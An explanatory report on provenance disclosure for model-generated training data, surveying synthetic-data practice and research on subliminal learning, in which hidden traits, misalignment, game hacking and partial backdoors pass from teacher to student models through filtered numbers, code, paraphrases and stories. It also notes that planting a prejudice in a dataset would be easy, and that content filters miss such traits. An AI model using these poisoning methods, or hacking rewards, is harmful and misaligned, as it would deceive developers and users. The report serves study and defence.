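# Provenance disclosure requirements for model-generated training data

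## What model-generated training data is and why its source might matter

Model-generated training data, usually called synthetic data, is text, code, images or judgements that an AI model produces and a developer then uses to train a model. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and until a few years ago people had written nearly all of it. Developers now add a great deal of text written by other models, because the supply of new web text has levelled off and because a strong model can produce worked solutions, dialogues and programs far more cheaply than people can. A provenance disclosure requirement obliges a developer to say which models produced that material.

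The phrase "synthetic data" also covers data outside the subject of this report. *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (Lee, 2025), a law review article, includes simulated roads on which self-driving trucks learn to drive. A statute that said only "synthetic data" would cover data from both road simulators and language models, even though the concern that one language model might copy another's habits doesn't apply to road simulators.

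### Distillation, base models and lineage

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) defines distillation as training a model to imitate another model's outputs. In practice, a developer collects prompts, runs them through an existing model, discards the answers that fail some check, and trains a new model to predict the rest token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In experiments, the existing model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Elsewhere, "generating model" is a better name for the teacher, because many developers use a model to tidy or reformat text without wanting the new model to resemble it.

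A base model is a pretrained model that developers train further, or fine-tune, to make later versions. A model's lineage consists of its base model, the fine-tuned versions in between, and every generating model that supplied training data at any stage.

Within a few steps, model-generated training data can trace back to more than one earlier model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the small models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released alongside its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek started from other companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in four sizes and Meta's Llama 3.1 in one, and trained them on R1's outputs. The Qwen-based models were trained on about 800,000 R1-curated examples. DeepSeek reported that they beat the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,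 was later used to generate training data. NVIDIA (2026) lists it among three models used to produce a mathematics dataset of 4.6 billion tokens in the model card (a public fact sheet) for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open-weight model. Through that dataset, Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data traces back to both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

### The main kinds

Question-and-answer pairs are the simplest kind of model-generated training data. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company extracted factual statements from encyclopedia articles and had a Qwen3 model write a quiz question from each statement and its context. Adding these questions late in the training of a smaller Nemotron model raised its accuracy on a factual test from 40.24 to 50.16. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method that Alibaba's developers applied to ordinary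 web pages, using a larger model from the same family as the model being trained.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its answer. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, the trace also includes every command and its result. NVIDIA produced about 370,000 such traces by having DeepSeek-V3.2 carry out tasks at a computer terminal. A model trained on traces learns a way of working as well as the answers. NVIDIA found that raw recordings of agents repairing software contained habits it did not want to teach, such as editing code without ever running the tests, and it filtered those recordings out.

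Rewritten web text starts from a published web page. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used SmolLM2, a small open-weight model, to rewrite web pages as tables, mathematics problems, FAQs and tutorials. They released the resulting 1.35 billion samples as FinePhrase. Most of the facts in such text come from the page, but the wording comes from the model, so a record that names only the website omits the source of the wording.

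The boundary of model-generated data is unclear. NVIDIA lists 427.9 billion tokens of web code as synthetic, with Microsoft's phi-4 as the generating model, though phi-4 was used to extract and clean code that was already online. A disclosure rule has to define whether cleaning counts as generating, because including or excluding a dataset this large changes the totals for model-generated data.

AI judgements are the easiest kind to overlook, since the judging model may contribute no text. For its chat data, NVIDIA sampled several replies from GLM-5, a Chinese model, and used another model to pick the best one. Developers also use models to sort human writing. Niklaus and colleagues, for example, chose good web pages using a classifier that scores educational value from 0 to 5 with the help of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

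A late stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training takes judgement down to the single token. The student writes its own answer, and a specialised teacher model grades every token of it. In its simplest form the grade for token *y* is

log P_teacher(*y* | *s*) − log P_student(*y* | *s*),

where *s* is the prompt plus everything written so far, and P is the probability that each model gives to *y* as the next token. A positive grade means that the teacher rates the token likelier than the student does, and training then makes the student likelier to write it. NVIDIA trained more than ten of these teachers, several of them from Nemotron 3 Ultra's own checkpoints. A rule about "text written by a model" would miss the whole procedure, although its purpose is to make the student imitate the teacher.

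### How much of it there is

Nemotron 3 Ultra is a convenient example of the scale of synthetic data use because NVIDIA published its training recipe. The company pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. Synthetic web text and synthetic material in the style of fine-tuning examples made up 47.4 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 43.3 per cent of the remaining 5 trillion, or about 46 per cent overall (more than 9 trillion tokens). This total excludes any synthetic text in the mathematics and code categories, so the true share is probably higher.

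The table gives a few of the datasets behind such totals. All are NVIDIA's except FinePhrase.

| Kind | Dataset | Amount | Generating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs | Fact-seeking questions | 35.0 billion tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 |
| Reasoning traces | Competitive programming | 3.5 million traces | gpt-oss-120b |
| Rewritten web text | Synthetic Common Crawl | 415.8 billion tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct |
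| Rewritten web text | FinePhrase | 486 billion tokens | SmolLM2 1.7B |
| Translated web text | Translated Synthetic Crawl | 389.9 billion tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Chat with an AI judge | Replies without visible reasoning | 646,738 examples | GLM-5, with a Qwen3-based reward model choosing the best of four |

### Deliberate and incidental text

For all the data in that table, a developer deliberately ran a model, knowing what it was, and kept the output. Deliberate use also includes buying or downloading data knowing that a model wrote it. For search training, for instance, NVIDIA used OpenResearcher, a public collection of research sessions that other people had generated with gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA did not run the model itself, but it knew which model had generated the sessions.

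Developers also collect model-written text by accident when they scrape the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6 per cent among pages on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5 per cent among pages on the least linked. These are shares of pages rather than of words, and developers filter a crawl before training on it, so the share in any particular training set may differ from 24 per cent.

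DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books, without any synthetic data. It also says that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. Both statements can be true, but a disclosure form with only a yes-or-no box for synthetic training data could not adequately record both.

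A disclosure rule must treat text that a developer generated with a model differently from AI text scraped from the web. A developer who ran the model has the prompts, the logs and usually the bill, and can easily name the model. Nobody has such records for scraped text. Visokay and colleagues needed two detectors and a statistical correction for the detectors' errors to estimate how common AI text is. In a multilingual test, one detector caught only about 15 per cent of the non-English AI text, so they used it only on English pages. Their methods do not identify the model that produced a given page.

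Developers could not meet a duty to name every model whose outputs appear in scraped web text. But exempting all web text would create a loophole, because a developer could post a model's outputs on a site and scrape them back. Developers can honestly report when they collected the pages and roughly how much of the text looks machine-written.

### Three reasons to ask about the source

A model trained on generated data (the student) can take on traits of the model that produced the data (the teacher). Some of these traits are visible in the data. NVIDIA found in internal audits that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed those examples with keyword filters. Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, mainly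 when teacher and student share a base model. Keyword filters cannot catch this effect, which is called subliminal learning.

The source of model-generated data also matters for contracts and intellectual property. Where a provider's terms forbid training on its model's outputs, the developer's right to use the data depends on which model generated it. Rights in the underlying documents matter too. OpenResearcher holds over 97,000 sessions, and NVIDIA kept about 21,700 after removing those whose source licences did not clearly allow commercial use. However, Lee argues that synthetic data can help developers avoid the copyright infringement and privacy problems that come with real-world data, so a disclosure rule that treated every synthetic example as suspect would discourage a useful practice.

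Data quality is the most clearly measured reason that the source matters. Niklaus and colleagues gave the same rewriting tasks to six small models from different families, then trained a new "student" model on each one's output, mixed equally with original web text. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, students scored 16.55 with text from SmolLM2 and 14.49 with text from Qwen 3, compared with 13.77 for a good set of ordinary web pages. Size was a poor predictor of quality. In one comparison, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version. Variety seems to explain part of the gap between families. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from each, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. The students had at most 6.2 billion parameters and the benchmarks were in English, so the ranking may not hold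 for a frontier model.

Another quality concern is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when developers train successive models mainly on the outputs of earlier ones. Developers guard against it by mixing in original text. With tutorial-style data, an even mix of original and synthetic text scored 14.30, compared with 12.32 for synthetic text alone.

The quality of training data largely shows up in tests of the finished model, whoever wrote the data, so quality is the weakest of these grounds for a legal duty. Tests can't show whether a developer had the right to use the data, because a model trained in breach of contract may score just as well as any other. They can reveal hidden traits only if the tester already has some idea what to look for.

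### Who wants to know

Firms that build on a model inherit its problems, so they have the most direct interest in the source of its training data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that business deployments often require clarity about data provenance and licensing. Arcee develops open-weight models for such customers and has an interest in the claim, but the claim suggests that some demand for disclosure exists without any law.

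Regulators need provenance information from many companies. If a widely used generating model turned out to have a serious flaw, someone would have to find every model trained directly or indirectly on its output, and no single customer can do that. According to NVIDIA's list, Qwen3-30B-A3B alone was used to rewrite web pages, translate text and write textbook mathematics.

Disclosure serves the public mostly by helping researchers and journalists check developers' claims. Lee argues that AI systems are already opaque and become more so when they train on data of unknown content and provenance. Lee therefore wants developers to disclose both the synthetic data and the process that generated it, which is much more than a list of model names and more than most developers would volunteer.

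### An invented example

Suppose a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model, B, to answer its customers' questions. It uses 100,000 examples, all of them deliberately generated:

- 50,000 from the firm's own earlier fine-tuned version of B
- 30,000 from a commercial model whose terms forbid such use
- 20,000 from an open-weight model of another family

The 50,000 in-house examples could pass hidden traits to the student, even though they look the least risky and raise no contract question apart from B's own licence. The model that generated them shares a base model with the student, and hidden traits pass most readily between models that do. Any data the firm used to train that earlier version is also part of the new model's lineage.

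The 30,000 commercial examples raise a contractual problem, and they are the part of the dataset the firm would least like to document. The firm may also be unable to judge the trait risk if the provider does not disclose which base model its product is derived from. The 20,000 examples from the other open-weight family are easy to deal with because the firm can read the licence, name the exact version and check the quality.

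All of this builds on B's own pretraining, in which the firm took no part. If B's developer scraped the web in the past few years, some of those pages also came from AI models that the firm cannot name.

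## Judging the risk: how hidden traits pass between models through data

In the invented example, the firm trained its new model on 50,000 examples from its earlier version of B. How much those examples matter depends on how readily hidden traits pass between models through data. Cloud and colleagues published the original experiments on this question in July 2025. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

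### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues started with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave a trait to one copy, the teacher. For the animal experiments, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before every request. The prompt told the teacher that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.

They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers. A typical reply looked like "285, 574, 384". A filter threw out every reply that broke a strict numbers-only format, so no word about owls could get through. The filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues drew 10,000 of the remaining examples for each student, so that all the students had the same amount of training data.

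The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt. The researchers fine-tuned it on the numbers, then asked it 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word". Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026). The figure was 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite.

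The second group, the control, also trained on number lists, but those lists came from a copy of the model with no owl prompt. If training on any list of numbers made a model talk about owls, both groups would have done so. The gap of about 48 percentage points therefore comes from a few sentences in the teacher's prompt, which the students never saw.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, an independent team (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reran the experiment with the original code. They used open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the original work. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, of which 10,000 were used for training. In Qwen2.5-7B, animal preferences passed from teacher to student much as before, and political preferences passed more strongly. A Qwen student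 mentioned Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers when its teacher's prompt favoured him, compared with about 0.06 per cent when it was trained on numbers from an unprompted model. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, and Ministral-8B hardly changed. The effect is real, but a developer can't assume that it will occur with every trait or model.

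### Code, reasoning traces and worse traits than owls

Because developers don't build products by training models on random numbers, Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with code and with reasoning traces for mathematics problems, both of which developers generate in bulk. They found the same kind of transfer.

They also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not want, for example by giving harmful advice. The researchers made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful answers. In the reasoning-trace version, they kept only traces that reached the correct answer and contained nothing objectionable, so a developer checking that dataset would have seen thousands of correct solutions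 to mathematics problems. The student again gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues accept that favourite animals are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since reported several more complex traits passing to student models. In one test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated data. In another, students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3 per cent of episodes. A student also partly acquired a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

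A teacher model can pass on a hidden trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, using another model only to score each output once. The judge's hidden trait reached the student through the scores, though the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

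Traits can also persist through several generations of models trained on one another's output. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples about owls and had it write numbers. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those numbers, had that copy write numbers for the next one, and continued for ten generations. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one generation and 21.1 per cent after ten, while the untouched model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers ran three such chains and picked two of the starting teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical. If the developer of the tenth-generation model disclosed only the model that generated its training data, the disclosure would omit the model that was trained on owl text.

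### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If teacher and student share their starting weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

Write *θ*₀ for the shared starting weights and *Δ* for the change that training made to the teacher, so that the teacher's weights are *θ*₀ + *Δ*. Let *J* be the table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small *Δ*, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. The student now takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, to shrink the squared difference. With *η* for the size of the step and *J*ᵀ for *J* with its rows and columns swapped, the change in the student's weights is

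*δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this expression as the one-step core of the theorem. To see whether the student has followed the teacher, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

*δ* · *Δ* = *η* |*JΔ*|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never runs against the teacher's change. The product is zero only if the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on the training prompts. The argument holds whatever the prompts are about.

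Suppose the teacher got its *Δ* from a small training step that made it name owls more often. Any student training step that overlaps with *Δ* then makes the student slightly more likely to name owls too, even if the student is being trained only to continue a list of numbers.

### An example with two weights

A toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its owl score, which represents how readily it names owls, is *a*. On one prompt, it outputs 2*a* + *b*. The teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so each has an owl score of 1 and outputs 3 on that prompt.

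Owl training raises the teacher's *a* to 1.2 and leaves *b* unchanged. As a side effect, the teacher's output on the number prompt rises to 3.4. The student trains only on that 3.4, and its own output is 0.4 too low. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the output, which is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08 and *b* rises by 0.04. The student's owl score is now 1.08, although a reader could not recognise anything about owls in its training data.

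The transfer doesn't require large numbers to stand for owls. If the output were −2*a* + *b*, the teacher's number would fall from −1 to −1.4. The student would lower its own output to match, partly by raising *a*, again by 0.08. If the output were *b* alone, the teacher's number would stay the same and nothing would pass to the student.

The guarantee disappears if the student has a different starting point. A student that starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.8 outputs 3.8 on the original prompt. Training moves this output towards 3.4 by lowering both weights, which drops the owl score to 0.92, while the teacher's is 1.2.

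### The handwritten-digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues showed the same thing in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora later ran a version of the experiment 100 times (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). Their network takes a 28-by-28-pixel image and has 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no meaning.

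The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only its ten digit outputs. Its three spare outputs changed too, because all 13 draw on the same inner layers. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, without any digits or labels. It still averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

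Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the overlap in the theorem was the cause. At each training step they compared the direction that improved the match on spare outputs with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two overlapped on about 78 per cent of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means that two directions are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Even an overlap far too small to notice in any one step can add up to a skill over many steps. When the researchers subtracted the overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

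### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to one small step, while real training takes thousands. Each later step starts from different weights, and the proof doesn't guarantee that those steps will keep following the teacher. Kitkana and Arora found that they mostly do in the digit test. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the mathematics to many steps and find that a helpful component survives, but without the theorem's guarantee.

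The proof also assumes the teacher has stayed close to the starting point. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, students did better as the teacher moved away from the start, up to a point, and then did worse.

More important for judging risk, the theorem rules out a student moving away from its teacher, but not a student staying where it is. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the fault, while a narrow network of a simpler kind passed on about 41 per cent of it. A developer cannot use the theorem to predict which result they will get.

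The theorem also doesn't fully match the language model experiment, because its formula uses the teacher's exact outputs, while the owl students trained on text that the researchers had sampled and filtered. The theorem makes the owl result much less mysterious, but it doesn't predict the 60 per cent figure.

### Why filtering by content fails

Developers normally clean generated data by searching for forbidden words or asking another model to flag bad examples. Both methods examine the meaning of one example at a time, but no example in the owl data has anything to do with owls. The teacher's prompt slightly shifts the odds of one number following another. The student learns this shift over 10,000 examples, though no single example reveals it.

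To find the trait in the data, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify examples by the trait behind them. They also tried in-context learning, which means putting examples into a model's prompt without training on them. Neither method reliably detected the trait, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples themselves. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell their panda-favouring teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

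Two other findings suggest that the numbers had no hidden meaning. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a student based on Qwen2.5, although a real message about owls should have worked on any competent model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the signal, although every number is still there.

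Another weakness of checking a dataset on its own is that its effect can depend on what a developer mixes with it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, roughly the same as before training. When the researchers added clean examples with a normal instruction, until the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the mixture, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 16 per cent. They built these datasets to produce the effect, so it may be rare in practice. Still, a supplier's statement that its data tested clean may not hold for the buyer's mixture.

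Data selection can instil a trait even without a teacher model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated uniformly random numbers and trained models to predict them, but skipped certain numbers, and changed the model's favourite animal by choosing which ones to skip. The result is preliminary, and the skipping was deliberate. If it holds up, a record that names the generating model will sometimes be incomplete unless it also includes how the developer selected the data.

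Content filters remain useful against traits that readers can see, such as the nationalism in the passages that NVIDIA removed. For hidden traits, the *Nature* paper concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how models behave.

### Paraphrases, stories and programs

Rewritten web pages make up a large part of today's synthetic data, so it matters whether rewriting can pass on a model's traits. Gisler, He and Qiu tested this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026). They had copies of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 plain sentences on subjects such as microscopes. Some copies had a prompt to love a particular animal and others had no prompt. A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. They then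 trained each student model on 10,000 paraphrases.

Students of the dolphin-favouring teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the unprompted teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was too uncertain to count as an effect.

Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences to paraphrase that attacked their favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and for eagles by 12.8. Paraphrases of the same insults by an unprompted model caused no significant change, so repeated mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. A developer who adds text against a suspected bias might fail to cancel it out.

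The set-up favoured transfer in some ways, because teacher and student were the same model and the students made ten training passes through the data. No human checked the paraphrases for faithfulness, although a second AI judge rejected only about 2 per cent of those the first accepted.

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues turned to social prejudice and to data that people actually buy and download. They made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on about 6,000 examples of reckless advice about extreme sports. Then they gave this teacher a prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that men are better leaders, and had it write stories and computer programs. A keyword filter and an AI judge removed every example with even an indirect reference to the group concerned.

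To measure the effect, the researchers asked the students questions that the context leaves open, such as who is likelier to be a good leader, where the only right answer is "unknown". Their bias score is

stereotype tendency × (1 − accuracy) × 100,

so it rises when a model picks the stereotyped answer and when it fails to recognise that there is no answer. The table gives the average increase over four stereotypes.

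| Student model | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

Each of these figures comes from the point in training with the largest increase, so it tends to be high. But the bias also appeared in free writing, where the share of biased answers from Llama students rose by up to 61.6 percentage points.

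Mathematics data carried almost none of the trait, with no increase above 2.5. Cho and colleagues suggest that a worked solution leaves little room for variation. This result does not show that mathematics data is safe, since Cloud and colleagues transmitted general misalignment through mathematics reasoning. A specific stereotype may be harder to transmit than a general tendency to misbehave.

This study is better evidence about sabotage than about accidents. Cho and colleagues had to use a misaligned teacher and specify the prejudice in its prompt. When they used an ordinary teacher, the students' bias scores fell. With the misaligned teacher and no stereotype in the prompt, scores rose by only 4.7 on average. An honest developer using an ordinary model is unlikely to reproduce these conditions by chance, but someone who wanted to plant a prejudice in a free dataset could do so easily.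 The researchers caught 15 of 24 biased datasets with a statistical test, but they had to know which prejudice to test for.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a deployed model accidentally acquiring a hidden trait from another model's data. In all the cases above, researchers planted the trait as part of an experiment.

The closest thing to an accidental transfer is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". Use of the word rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and it kept rising in later versions. OpenAI's investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to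 responses without the personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which model-written answers containing the word went back into fine-tuning data and made the next model more likely to use it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI found many examples containing the word in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

This was a real accident in a widely used product, and OpenAI's own model-generated data probably helped spread it, though the company doesn't separate that from the effect of the rewards. The word appeared in the data, where a text search found it and OpenAI could filter it out, so this was not subliminal learning. The investigators could also look for the source inside their own company. An outside firm that had bought the same answers as training data, without a record of which model wrote them, would have had a harder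 time finding it.

The lack of a documented hidden case is only weak reassurance. People noticed the goblins because they could read them, but OpenAI still took months to find the cause. Hidden traits can also escape testing. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still detected the trait.

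However, the experiments make transfer easier than ordinary development does. The typical student is a small model that learns from one teacher with one exaggerated trait and is then tested with questions about exactly that trait. A commercial model learns from human text mixed with the output of dozens of models, then goes through much more training. None of the experiments above measured how much of a hidden trait would survive that process. The experiments are most realistic in having the student learn from a closely related model, because developers often generate data with their own earlier models.

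## Working out which facts about the generating model matter

A disclosure form could include dozens of fields about a generating model, from its licence to its parameter count. Where hidden traits are the concern, a field is worth including only if the answer would change someone's estimate of whether a trait will reach the student, or help them decide which trait to test for. The evidence is strongest for including the base model.

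### The shared-base condition

Cloud and colleagues' number lists passed traits between copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen student. Animal preferences did sometimes pass between two differently named models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI built both from the same starting weights. A customer could not have guessed that from the product names, so a form requiring only the model's name would not have revealed the connection.

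A shared base model did not guarantee transfer. When Cloud and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, they found transfer for cats, pandas, penguins and phoenixes but not for the other animals they tried.

Two later tests support the condition. *Beyond Owls* reports a version of its letter-counting test with a Qwen3.6 teacher and a student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. The student counted correctly 9.5 per cent of the time, against 9.3 per cent for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a test in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, another open model family. Qwen students of OLMo teachers named cats, dogs and tigers less often than untrained Qwen did. For OLMo students of Qwen teachers, the largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent,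 while tigers fell from 11.3 to 6.2 per cent.

If the evidence stopped there, a form could ask for the base model and little else.

### Does the effect depend on a cheap training method?

Many developers fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small add-on. For one table of weights *W*₀, the fine-tuned version is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

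where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that training fills in, *α* sets how strongly they count, and the rank *r* sets how thin they are. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in their place.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that hidden transfer is a by-product of LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. If they are right, developers who use full fine-tuning don't need to worry about hidden traits. Outsiders can't check the original GPT results against this theory, because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

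In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed the claim. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but small add-ons need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

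LoRA is one form of regularization, which is any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Feng and colleagues found that regularization made a student more susceptible to stray influences. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists named cats in 0 per cent of its answers, but adding a penalty that kept its weights small raised the rate to about 80 per cent. Their hypothesis is that a favourite animal is a simple change to a model, and that regularization steers training towards simple changes rather than memorising the lists.

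These figures are close to a worst case, since the researchers reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely pick the rate at which the model best predicts examples held back from training. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank, though cats and dolphins still did.

The claim that only LoRA transmits traits therefore looks wrong, but full fine-tuning does seem to resist transmission at the scale of a typical small project. The form should include a question about the training method, but no answer should be treated as a guarantee.

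### How much of the base model has to match?

Two models can share starting weights, training text, the order of that text, size or design. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) separates these factors using Pythia and OLMo, small open models that exist in many deliberately varied versions. The researchers trained student models on numbers from a teacher biased toward a target animal, and controls on numbers from the same model without the bias. They counted a student as affected only if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

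| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

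A shared start is not strictly necessary: even when both starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 students passed the test, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. The failed cross-family tests could have missed an effect this small. Tang and colleagues ran roughly 26,000 students in that condition and measured probabilities instead of counting answers, which makes small effects easier to detect. However, the gains in the table exclude students that showed no effect, and many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

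The gap between the first row and the rest matters most for a disclosure form. Sharing only the starting weights gave much weaker transfer than sharing the whole trained model. In OLMo, pairs that shared starting weights but not training text showed no more transfer than pairs that shared neither. The form's field should therefore name the finished pretrained model.

The disclosure should also name the exact version of the generating model. Tang and colleagues tested pairs of checkpoints, the copies that developers save during pretraining, and found that transfer stayed weak for a long time and then rose sharply. Some checkpoints were better teachers than students. For example, numbers generated by Pythia's 85,000-step checkpoint changed later checkpoints more than they changed that checkpoint. A developer therefore can't rule out effects on other models by showing that a generating model's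 data has little effect on a copy of the same model.

Public labels can be wrong about these facts. Tang and colleagues found that a set of released Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not, and they had to retrain two models themselves.

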